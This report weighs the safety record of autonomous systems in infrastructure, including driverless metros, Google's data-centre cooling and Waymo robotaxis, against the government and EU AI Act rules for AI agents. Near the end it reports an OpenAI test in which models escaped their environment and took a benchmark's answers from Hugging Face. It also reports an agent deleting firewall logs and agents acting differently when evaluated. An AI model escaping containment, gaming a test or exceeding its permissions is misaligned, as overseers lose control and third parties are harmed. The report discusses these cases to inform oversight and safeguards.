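| Google's data-centre cooling | Advised from 2016, acts alone within limits since 2018 | Cooling plant at a few sites | Live use at several data centres | The same plant under ordinary control |
| Waymo's robotaxis | Acts alone, can ask remote staff for information | Surface streets in five US urban areas | 271.3 million miles to June 2026 | Human drivers in the same areas |
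| AI on non-emergency lines | Acts alone, transfers some callers | Calls to the non-emergency number | 35,000 calls in six months in one county | None in the centres' figures |
| Adaptive traffic signals | Acts alone within fixed limits | Junctions with working detectors | Nine junctions in Pittsburgh's first trial | The previous signal timings |

### Driverless metros

Kobe opened a driverless line in 1981 and Lille in 1983, and by 2018 cities had over 1,000 km of fully automated metro. Two systems control the trains on these lines. Automatic train operation (ATO) replaces the driver. It starts the train, chooses its speed and stops it at the platform. Automatic train protection (ATP) only enforces speed and distance limits. It receives the length of clear track ahead, calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time, and applies the emergency brake if the train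 goes faster.

The calculation is short. Suppose a train at 80 km/h (22.2 metres a second) needs two seconds before its brakes take hold and then loses one metre per second of speed every second. Its stopping distance is:

22.2 × 2 + 22.2² / (2 × 1) ≈ 291 metres

With 250 metres of clear track ahead, the highest safe speed is about 74 km/h, and automatic train protection (ATP) enforces that limit whatever speed automatic train operation (ATO) commands. Engineers usually build ATP to SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level. They can hold ATO to a much lower standard because most of its errors only make trains late. This is the simplex idea with a simple fallback, which is to stop the train. The fallback has exceptions, such as a train on fire, which should normally reach the next station before it stops.

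Serious accidents on driverless train lines have been rare, and the known ones mostly involve a gap in the safety systems. In Osaka in 1993, a train failed to stop at a terminus, injuring more than 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire left a train's motors set to the old direction of travel, so it ran backwards into the buffers. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an empty train being driven by hand after a fault hit an automatic one, also injuring more than 200 people.

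The worst accident happened on a line with drivers aboard. In Washington, D.C., in June 2009, the track equipment failed to detect a stopped train, so the following train received permission to travel at full speed. Its operator pulled the emergency brake too late to prevent a collision that killed nine people. The automatic train operation (ATO) system had operated as commanded. Automatic driving was therefore only as safe as train detection, and having an operator in the cab did not compensate for the detection failure.

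A fair comparison of accident rates would require train-kilometres for driverless lines and for similar lines with drivers, many of which also have automatic train protection (ATP). Without that comparison, the record is stronger evidence for using a separate protection system than for removing drivers.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Cooling a data centre means choosing settings for chillers, pumps and cooling towers, which affect one another in ways that are hard to write down as rules. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on past sensor readings and used them to recommend settings to the operators. It reported that this cut cooling energy use by 40% in a live test.

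In 2018 Google let the software apply its settings directly. Every five minutes it took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use and the future conditions for many combinations of settings, and chose the cheapest combination that met the safety constraints. Several safeguards limited what could go wrong:

- The software discarded actions if it had low confidence in its prediction.
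- The local control system checked each command against limits that the operators had set.
- If communication failed or a constraint was violated, the plant went back to its ordinary rules.
- Operators could leave AI control at any time.

DeepMind said it had deliberately kept the system's limits tight, even though this saved less energy. Savings grew from 12% at the start to about 30% after some months, as the system collected more data.

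Later publications suggest that the result depends less on one elaborate model. Lazic and colleagues (2018), in *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*, controlled fans and water valves on a Google server floor with a simple linear model. Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, applied the approach at two commercial sites and saved about 9% and 13% of energy, well below Google's 30%. Each comparison was with conventional control, so the saving depends partly on how good that control was.

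All of these figures come from the developers, and they measure energy. A safety assessor would rather know how often the local controller rejected a command or the plant fell back to its ordinary rules. DeepMind's 2018 account describes the safeguards but does not give that number.

### Robotaxi crash rates

Robotaxis have the best statistics of any system here and a much less orderly environment than a metro. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its published rates and differences imply these counts:

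| Crashes involving | Waymo's cars | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts, assuming that crashes are independent and that the human crash rate is known exactly. They therefore account for chance variation but not for error in the human baseline, which is the harder problem.

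Waymo builds that baseline from police-reported crashes and official mileage in the counties where it operates, using only data on passenger vehicles on surface streets. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. For injury crashes, it adds an allowance for the 32% that people never report to the police. It counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because a crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles and a fleet's record counts each of its own.

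The allowance for unreported crashes raises the human rate by nearly half (1 / 0.68 = 1.47). Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

### An independent count

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes several sceptics, including Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology. Liu said in January 2026 that he hadn't seen an unbiased, transparent analysis of robotaxi safety. Six months later the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published such an analysis.

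*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the crash reports that operators of automated vehicles must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. The researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Of 736 crashes from all operators, 159 met this standard, including the doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

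That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The overall injury result is very close to Waymo's, but the cities differ:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's analysis: Waymo / human drivers | Teoh and colleagues: Waymo / human drivers |
|---|---|---|
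| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 (90% lower) | 0.31 / 1.27 (76% lower) |
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 (71% lower) | 0.25 / 1.33 (81% lower) |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 (65% lower) | 0.39 / 1.73 (77% lower) |

The two human baselines for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. The allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area while Waymo gave more weight to the streets its cars use. A buyer who sees "90% safer in San Francisco" therefore has good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, but the 90% figure depends on the method used.

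Liu objected that Waymo's cars mostly drove on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. The IIHS team excluded motorways, but 48% of Waymo's crashes still happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of crashes involving human drivers. The researchers couldn't adjust for this difference because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit.

The independent study's data also isn't fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the operators wrote the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) suggests that the wording of the descriptions matters. It used a language model to determine from them which vehicle struck the other. Of 26 crashes in which the contact points showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, the model classified only seven that way. Human readers may be less swayed by the operator's framing, but they read the same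 descriptions.

### Empty cars, deaths and new software

About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes the IIHS team studied were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang estimated the effect of this by comparing the share of crashes that injured anyone. It was 65.6% for human drivers and 28.1% for driverless cars overall, but 43.8% for driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell just as much. This supports the claim that the cars crash less, but it doesn't show that a passenger is 82% less likely to be hurt.

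Deaths are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, while Americans drive about 80 million miles per death. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo car, including these two, for which the company wasn't directly responsible, but counts each death in human driving only once, even if several vehicles were involved.

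The IIHS data allow a closer comparison with human drivers in the same areas, who were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or once per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been involved in 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, and they were involved in two. With so few events, Waymo's true rate could be between one per 18 million and one per 520 million miles. The safety researcher Phil Koopman thinks a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths alone.

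Koopman also wants companies to "reset the odometer" after a major software update, since the new version might be worse. That is more practical for measuring injuries than deaths. If each version drove 16 million miles, human drivers covering the same distance would have about 60 injury crashes and three or four serious ones by Waymo's estimate, and a third of a fatal crash at the IIHS rate. A month or two of driving could then show whether a new version causes more injuries, but no single version would drive far enough to show anything about deaths.

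The average driver may be the wrong standard too, because the average includes drunk and distracted people. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, Koopman would compare the software with a careful and competent driver who adapts to the situation. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into a Waymo that hit a child near a school (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Koopman's question is whether the car should already have been going more slowly through a chaotic school drop-off, however fast it reacted.

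### Encounters with emergency services

The crash data from the 271 million miles do not include incidents in which a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without touching it. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and fire crews, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency gave companies until the end of the month to explain their remedies, but had not opened a formal safety investigation, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

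Officials in San Francisco had told the agency that some problems were returning after earlier improvement. *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* quotes the fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, as saying that the cars often block fire stations and that "their default is to freeze". In Austin, a Waymo blocked an ambulance after a mass shooting on 1 March. Police trained for such situations moved it quickly, according to Legal Reader's *Robotaxi Malfunctions are Raising Safety Concerns*. Texas tightened its robotaxi rules in June after such incidents, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

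It is unclear how common this is. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) mentions at least six cases in which police or firefighters had to move a stuck car, including one on a motorway that took about 30 minutes, and says Waymo declined to give a total. Calculating a rate would also require the number of emergency scenes the cars passed without trouble. A comparison with human drivers would require a figure for them too, but they file no report when they block an ambulance. The known cases look far too few to cancel out 55 avoided serious crashes, but counts of robotaxi harm may omit patients who die because an ambulance came four minutes late.

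### Emergency calls and traffic signals

Call centres that use AI on non-emergency lines would need to know how many callers in real danger the software failed to pass on. Even a record with no misses would be weak evidence until the software had handled many such callers. If one in 1,000 of Lake County's 35,000 calls came from someone with an unrecognised emergency, there would be only 35 test cases. Even if the AI transferred all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 8%. The centre would also have to find the missed cases, for example by matching its calls with later ambulance runs to the same address.

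The evidence on dispatch support is stronger because researchers have tested it against a control group. The trial of Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest model found no significant gain from the model's alerts, although a vendor who reported only its accuracy would have called it a success.

Most published outcomes for traffic signals are travel times, many of them measured by developers. The Carnegie Mellon team behind Surtrac, software that retimes signals from live detector data, tested it at nine junctions in Pittsburgh in 2012 and reported about 25% shorter journeys and 40% less waiting. Google's Green Light analyses driving patterns from Google Maps but only suggests new timings, which city engineers may adopt. Google claims up to 30% fewer stops. Before-and-after tests like Pittsburgh's overstate the new system's benefit if nobody had updated the old timings for years.

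Neither result measures crashes or ambulance delays. The monitor in the signal cabinet still guards against conflicting green lights under the new timings, but a city has to check for itself how those timings affect fire engines on nearby streets.

### Does the record transfer to language-model agents?

The successful systems operate in a narrow range of conditions, have a safe state they can fall back to, and have a separate layer that enforces their limits. Metros have all three, as does the cooling system, whose ordinary rules can take over immediately. Robotaxis operate in a wider range of conditions and have a weaker safe state, and their record is worst in situations where stopping is the wrong thing to do.

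Waymo also keeps adjusting the conditions in which its cars operate. In May 2026 it paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites, although none of them had crashed near motorway construction in Phoenix, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. An operator cannot restrict an agent that reads dispatch notes, weather warnings and radio messages in the same way, because the agent has no equivalent of a list of permitted roads.

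Proposed agents differ by this test. A language model that picks temperature targets for a chemical reactor, with a conventional controller underneath, resembles Google's cooling system, so that system's record gives it some support. An agent that disconnects power lines works in a grid where doing nothing can be as dangerous as a wrong action. Protective relays guard individual pieces of equipment, but no simple device guards the whole grid. For an ambulance dispatch agent, there is no agreed way to measure how bad a decision is. The good record of metros comes from a different kind of problem than the ones these last two agents face.

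A protection layer's record comes from working behind a controller that rarely issues dangerous commands. Suppose the controller issues one dangerous command every 10,000 hours, and the layer misses one in 10,000 of them. An accident then happens once in 100 million hours. If an agent replaces the controller and issues a dangerous command every hour, the same layer misses one every 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months. Operators who want to reuse a protection layer therefore need to count how often it has had to intervene and estimate how often it would have to with the new agent.

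These records also reflect the work of people. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues in Zipper's article that a safety claim should include the human "babysitting" behind the cars. An auditor found that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry practice, but the crash rate is still a result of the cars and their remote staff together, and it may not hold for an agency that uses the same software with half the staff.

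### Failures that happen together

An average can hide how failures are spread over time. For example, two fleets of 3,000 robotaxis could each have cars that get stuck in the road for an average of one hour a year. In the first fleet, this happens at random, so on average a third of a car is stuck at any moment and a tow truck can deal with it. In the second, all 3,000 cars get stuck in the same hour, on average once a year. Both fleets have the same number of stuck hours per mile, but the second fleet's failure blocks ambulances across the city. The second fleet also has a 47% chance of getting through its first nine months without a failure.

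Miles driven count as separate tests only for faults that affect cars independently. Waymo's 271 million miles include an enormous number of left turns but only a handful of city-wide power cuts, including San Francisco's in December 2025, so they provide few tests of how its cars handle a power cut. Shared software also reduces the number of separate tests, because the same fault can affect every car that runs it. NHTSA estimated in January that 3,067 vehicles ran the same generation of Waymo's driving system. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about 19 cases of cars passing stopped school buses in Austin, a behaviour that any of the 3,067 might share. Waymo had to recall the software.

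The fleet's cars also share a team of remote assistants, which Blasting News puts at about 70 people. If all 3,067 cars asked for help at once and each assistant could answer two requests a minute, the last car would wait about 22 minutes, even though the same team would look generously staffed on an ordinary day.

Operating records also overstate the experience of language-model agents that share one model. Ten years of good service at 100 sites would look like 1,000 years of experience, but it would include at most ten years of experience with events that can affect many sites at once, such as a faulty update or a failed data centre. An operator can get a more accurate figure by counting the shared shocks the system has been through, such as storms, network failures and model updates, and recording how many sites had problems each time.

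## What governments and regulators require

Few AI agents have controlled infrastructure long enough to have a track record, so governments have had to take a position without one. Most of what they have published about such agents is advice that operators can legally ignore. The broadest law is the European Union's AI Act, but its duties for infrastructure don't apply until 2 December 2027.

### Advice on operational technology

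CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published advice on AI in operational technology (OT) in December 2025. Their firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Such models can invent plausible but false data, and an operator may act on it. The statement covers only physical safety, so a language model could still, for example, draft a maintenance schedule.

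They are less strict about control in general. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, but they do not ban it. If the AI only makes recommendations, these can go through the plant's usual process for approving changes. If it changes the control logic itself, operators should add points at which a person steps in, which can be triggered by a safety threshold or a second sensor. For example, an agent that runs a pump might have to wait for approval whenever its reading of the tank level differs from that of an independent gauge.

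For data sharing, the agencies prefer a design in which the plant sends out copies of its data and leaves no inward connection open. If an AI system can enter the plant's network to query the sensors, anyone who takes over that system can get in too. The preferred design suits software that only analyses data, but it restricts agents that operate equipment, because they have to send commands back. Their designers would need a separate, tightly controlled path for those commands, and could put a safety gate on it.

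The agencies also want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that determine when this happens. Operators should write down how to bypass or replace the AI system and include its failures in their emergency plans. Staff should keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI's output against other instruments or what they can see and hear.

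Testing should begin on purpose-built equipment, where rough simulations allow quick changes. More realistic tests should follow, with real controllers connected but nothing in live service. The system should go into production only after these tests, and testing should continue there. The agencies don't specify how many tests are enough or what failure rate is acceptable.

They also ask operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. Their worked example is a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It should cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, with few false alarms. If it goes wrong, the company may replace a part too early. An operator who wants to apply the method to an agent that opens circuit breakers must work out much harder requirements alone.

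Some of the most practical advice concerns contracts with vendors. Operators should require vendors to disclose any AI in their products and to report any sign that it can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should also keep the right to switch AI features off, and ask whether the product can run without a constant internet connection. A small water company may have little bargaining power over these terms, but it can at least find out whether its new controller contains an AI model.

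### Advice on AI agents

In May 2026 six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published advice on agents in particular, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It deals mainly with language-model agents in IT systems and refers readers to the December document for OT. The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario:

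| Category | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker uses its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool, inherits a purchasing agent's access and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure, for example because software checks permissions only at start-up | A customer-support agent keeps relying on old permissions after an attacker has compromised one of its components |
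| Behaviour | The agent does something unintended, or someone manipulates it | An agent told to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs deletes them |
| Structural | Connections between agents and tools spread an error | Agents replan repeatedly until the system is overloaded, then accept false outputs as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace a decision to its cause | Several agents together produce a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide which step caused it |

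In the firewall example, the person who gave the instruction wasn't allowed to delete the logs, but the agent was. The same problem could arise in dispatch, where an agent with access to the traffic signals might retime them because of a message from a crew member who has no access. The agent therefore has to check what the sender is allowed to request as well as what it is allowed to do itself.

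The agencies' main recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They suggest that organisations also consider simpler remedies, including dropping repetitive tasks of little value.

The agencies add rules for agents whose actions could do serious damage. An agent should not carry out a high-impact action without human approval. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They should classify each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies recommend approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by a human as well when the stakes are high. Agreement among agents is worth less if they all run on the same model, as the safety adviser and the operators did in the simulated nuclear control room.

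Two recommendations on fallback can conflict. One is that an uncertain agent should, by default, stop and refer the problem to a person. The other is that an agent should keep working in part when some of its functions fail. The first suits an agent that edits records, but in a city-wide emergency it would produce the same kind of queue that left Waymo's cars waiting in the road. A dispatch service would therefore need the second, with a limited set of actions that the agent may continue while it waits for a person.

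The agencies recommend testing agents in closed-off environments, simulating attacks and running trials at different levels of autonomy. They say operators should then extend an agent's access in stages and withdraw it after failures. But they warn that such tests can establish little, because small changes in wording can alter the results and agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. They say gaps in current methods can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

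They therefore also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of looking for dangerous interactions among people, software and equipment. It suits failures like those of London's ambulance computer and the UK's flight-plan software better than a checklist that examines each component alone.

### Agents in cyber defence

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote about the subject again on 24 July, after an OpenAI test went wrong. OpenAI had given a combination of models a benchmark that measured their maximum ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models left their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted. They then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to get the benchmark's solution. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the test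 doesn't show how often a deployed agent would do this.

The directorate still encourages organisations to use agents in cyber defence, where it thinks they could make defenders much more capable. It advises starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and adding autonomy as confidence grows. People should approve high-impact actions, monitor the agent, and be able to stop it and, where necessary, reverse its actions.

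Whether an action can be reversed depends on the physical process as well as the command. A defender can block a suspicious network address and unblock it a minute later with little harm. Disconnecting a controller that may be under attack is also easy to undo on the network, but if the controller was running a pump, a tank may have overflowed in the meantime. An operator therefore can't let an agent take every action that can be undone on the network.

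The incident is also a reason for caution about relying on isolation, one of the protections the directorate recommends. OpenAI's models got out through software that was meant to be part of a contained environment. If an agent has any route to the equipment, its operator has to assume that the software guarding that route may have a similar flaw.

### What EU law treats as high-risk

The AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that qualify. One entry covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Another covers emergency calls and dispatch.

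The infrastructure entry depends on the meaning of "safety component". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), from May 2026, would include a system only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical damage that could hurt people or property. It might do this by detecting danger, spotting essential maintenance, preventing or limiting harm, or supervising another safety system. The Commission gives many examples, including these:

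| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes |
| Gives some road users priority at signals | Predicts road maintenance as one precaution among several |
| Measures pressure in a drinking-water network | Predicts the load on a digital network |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Detects suspicious email addresses |

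An agent that retimes signals for an ambulance would therefore be high-risk, while one that only shows a traffic engineer where queues form would probably not be. An agent can still be high-risk if a human must approve its actions. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's position is that human involvement doesn't rule out high-risk status, because that status depends on the system's intended purpose.

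The draft also excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity. The exclusion makes sense for a program that looks for stolen passwords, but an agent that may disconnect a pump controller during an attack can cause physical damage even if its only purpose is defence. Australia's voluntary advice is more cautious about such agents than the Commission's reading of the binding law.

On the Commission's reading, an infrastructure system is also high-risk only if a member state has designated the organisation using it as critical under a separate directive. Two cities could therefore run the same traffic agent, and only one would be using a high-risk system. The vendor may not know which, because a critical operator doesn't have to disclose its status and can instead demand compliance in the purchase contract.

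### A changed definition

In July 2026 the EU amended the definition of a safety component through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- It fulfils a safety function, which means that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

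Lawmakers add in the explanatory text that the provider determines a system's intended purpose. Systems meant only for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation have no safety function.

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that switches power lines to reduce energy losses. Its purpose is efficiency, so it has no safety function. But a wrong switch could cut off a hospital, so the second part of the definition seems to cover it. The Commission's draft suggests otherwise, since it would count infrastructure systems only if they perform a safety function. The Commission wrote that draft before the amendment. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives the planned end of the consultation on the draft as 23 July, the day before the EU published the new law.

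The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Until the Court does, an operator would be safer to assume that an agent able to cut a hospital's power is high-risk, however its vendor classifies it.

The Commission would also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. This could reward good design, because a vendor that puts an agent behind a simple, trusted controller might avoid the high-risk duties. But the rule works only if the backup is independent of the agent, and a digital twin that relies on the agent's data is not independent.

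### What high-risk status requires

The requirements for high-risk systems address risks such as unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. Providers must have a quality management system and a plan for monitoring their product after release, and they must report serious incidents. If these rules work, they could produce records of failures, which operators now rarely publish.

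Article 14 requires human oversight, but it doesn't seem to require a person to approve each action. A separate rule on biometric searches forbids police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the software's output. The Commission's draft describes this rule as additional to Article 14. Police would hardly need it if Article 14 already required a person to confirm every output. An infrastructure agent that acts unless a person vetoes it, or acts alone within set limits, may therefore be lawful if people can oversee it properly. Experiments with real operators so far give little reason to assume that they can.

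Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, independent assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems. The provider of a traffic or grid agent would therefore assess its own product. National authorities would supervise the agent afterwards, even if the same company had built both it and the underlying general-purpose model. The EU's AI Office alone supervises most other systems whose provider also built the underlying model. These could include an emergency-call agent.

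A national regulator may know its grid operators well but have no staff who can evaluate a language model. The AI Office is more likely to have such staff, but they may have no experience with emergency dispatch. The law requires national authorities to cooperate with the Office on the systems the Office supervises.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The European Union says the main reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Without the standards, companies would have had to show compliance before there was an agreed way to do so.

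If a vendor has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* in the newsletter datalawgy. An ambulance service that installs an agent in late 2027 might therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

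This exemption fits a pressure sensor better than an AI agent. A sensor can stay the same for ten years, but a vendor might replace an agent's language model every three months. If each new model counts as a significant change, the exemption would end almost at once. If it doesn't, the agent's behaviour could change completely while it legally remains the same product. The first reading protects the public better, but it could tempt vendors to keep an old model when a newer one would make fewer mistakes.

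### Rules for particular sectors and the United States

The EU has kept civil aviation's own safety system. When the Commission writes detailed aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, but it doesn't have to create a second approval process. Similarly, the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

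Member states may also set up schemes for testing AI in some regulated products under real conditions. The provider has to agree a test plan with the authority first. Such testing could be a useful next step for an agent that has passed its simulator tests.

CISA and its partners state that their joint December advice imposes no requirements and overrides no laws or regulations. They also warn that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that already apply to critical infrastructure. A nuclear operator can't cite the advice as permission to use an agent, and a grid company still has to satisfy its own regulator.

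In the United States, measures that cover parts of the subject include rules for federal agencies' high-impact AI, a 2024 Department of Homeland Security framework and a 2025 Montana law on infrastructure controlled by AI. Robotaxis show how binding American rules can work. Crash reporting and recalls take effect mostly once the cars are on the road, so the public is exposed to the software while the data accumulates.

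In air traffic control, the limits on the SMART planning platform come from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration uses its own tool.

### The main texts compared

| | Force | Human oversight | Testing | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint advice on OT, December 2025 | Voluntary | Limit active control without a human in the loop | In stages, from test equipment to live service | Return to conventional automation or manual control |
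| Joint advice on agents, May 2026 | Voluntary | Approval before high-impact actions | Simulated attacks, trials at several levels of autonomy | Stop and ask a person, keep some functions working |
| Australia's note on cyber defence, July 2026 | Voluntary | Approval for high-impact or sensitive actions | Simulated attacks and security assessments | Halt the agent, reverse its actions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding, from December 2027 for infrastructure | Required by Article 14 | The provider assesses its own infrastructure system, then monitors it | Covered by general requirements on robustness |

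The voluntary texts are more specific than the binding one about what an operator should do, but less specific about who is responsible. None of them sets a maximum failure rate for an agent, whereas safety integrity levels do so for conventional protective equipment.

### A grid action needed within a second

If a large power station fails, the grid may have to disconnect some customers within a second to avoid a wider blackout. The supervisor in the earlier example needed 28 seconds to cancel a bad plan, so nobody could approve the disconnection in time.

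Under the December advice, a language model shouldn't make the decision, because it concerns physical safety and the model might be too slow. Another kind of AI could be fast enough, but the agencies want to limit active control without a human in the loop. The May advice requires "prior human approval" for high-impact actions. If this means a human must approve each action, it rules out the agent. It could also mean that engineers approve a rule months ahead that sets which districts the software may disconnect and at what grid frequency. The second reading makes more sense here, since grid protection already works this way.

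EU law appears more permissive. Software that limits damage to the grid performs a safety function, so it would be high-risk if a designated critical operator used it. The provider could still sell it after meeting the requirements, and Article 14 probably doesn't require human approval within that second.

False alarms are a further obstacle. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare a system's false positive rate with how often the real event occurs. If software that can disconnect customers checks the grid once a second, it makes about 31.5 million decisions a year. With one false alarm in 10 million checks, it would wrongly disconnect customers about three times a year. If real emergencies happen once a year, about three out of four disconnections would be mistakes.

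The best solution under all these texts is to leave the fast action to conventional protection and use the agent beforehand. The agent could study the next day's grid and propose which customers to disconnect first, and an engineer would have hours to check the proposal. The agent would have no access to the breakers. This is less flexible, because settings chosen in advance might not suit an unexpected event, but a language model would be too slow to change them during the event anyway.

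### An agent that only ranks emergency calls

Suppose an agent reads notes on waiting emergency calls and ranks the calls by urgency. It doesn't send ambulances or control equipment. A dispatcher always chooses which call to handle next, so the agent's authority level is advice.

The order still matters a great deal. If 30 callers are waiting and the dispatcher takes one every two minutes, the last caller waits 58 minutes. She could read all 30 notes and correct the list, but the service bought the agent because she doesn't have time to do that, so she will mostly start at the top.

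The advice on OT barely applies, because the ranking doesn't control a physical process. The advice on agents does apply, and this use probably conflicts with it, because emergency calls are sensitive and not low-risk. The agencies also ask for human approval of high-impact "outputs" as well as actions, which includes a ranking that leaves a stroke patient at number 30. But a dispatcher could satisfy that wording by accepting the whole list with one click, which wouldn't protect the patient.

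The EU lists emergency calls and dispatch separately, which makes the ranking agent a clear candidate for high-risk status. Human involvement doesn't remove that classification, even if a vendor argues that the dispatcher makes the real decision. The EU's approach suits this case better than a test based on control of equipment, because the ranking agent, like the grid agent, can cause deaths even though it doesn't control equipment.

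A dispatch service could reduce the risk by letting the agent move calls up the list but never down. It could also require a person to look at any call that has waited more than five minutes. With 30 callers waiting, the second rule would soon apply to most of them, so the service would need extra staff at busy times. Ordinary software can easily enforce both rules, and neither requires the dispatcher to judge the agent's reasoning.

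### Does the advice lag behind practice?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents kept to low-risk tasks, although they acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Operators who already use agents for riskier tasks can fairly complain that this advice offers them little help. San Diego, for example, began using AI to answer calls two months before the agencies published their advice. The AI decides whether to transfer callers who may be in danger, which is hard to describe as a low-risk task.

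Delaying the use of agents can also cause harm. If a call centre is so short of staff that people can't get through, an imperfect agent may be safer than an unanswered call. The agencies advise comparing agents with other solutions, which allows for this argument, but they also limit agents to low-risk tasks, which excludes most cases where it would apply.

The agencies have good reasons for caution, though. They don't think current tests can reliably validate an agent, and the OpenAI incident shows that a capable agent can get around a barrier its developers trusted. CISA and its partners also say that international AI standards are designed mainly for IT and contain too little that applies to OT. An operator that adopts agents early may be unable to return to manual operation, because staff forget the procedure. Other organisations' use of agents doesn't resolve these concerns, especially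 when those organisations publish few figures on failures.

The case for caution is strongest for equipment that conventional controllers already run well, because the operator gives up some efficiency to avoid a risk that nobody can measure yet. The case is weaker for understaffed services, where delays already harm people.

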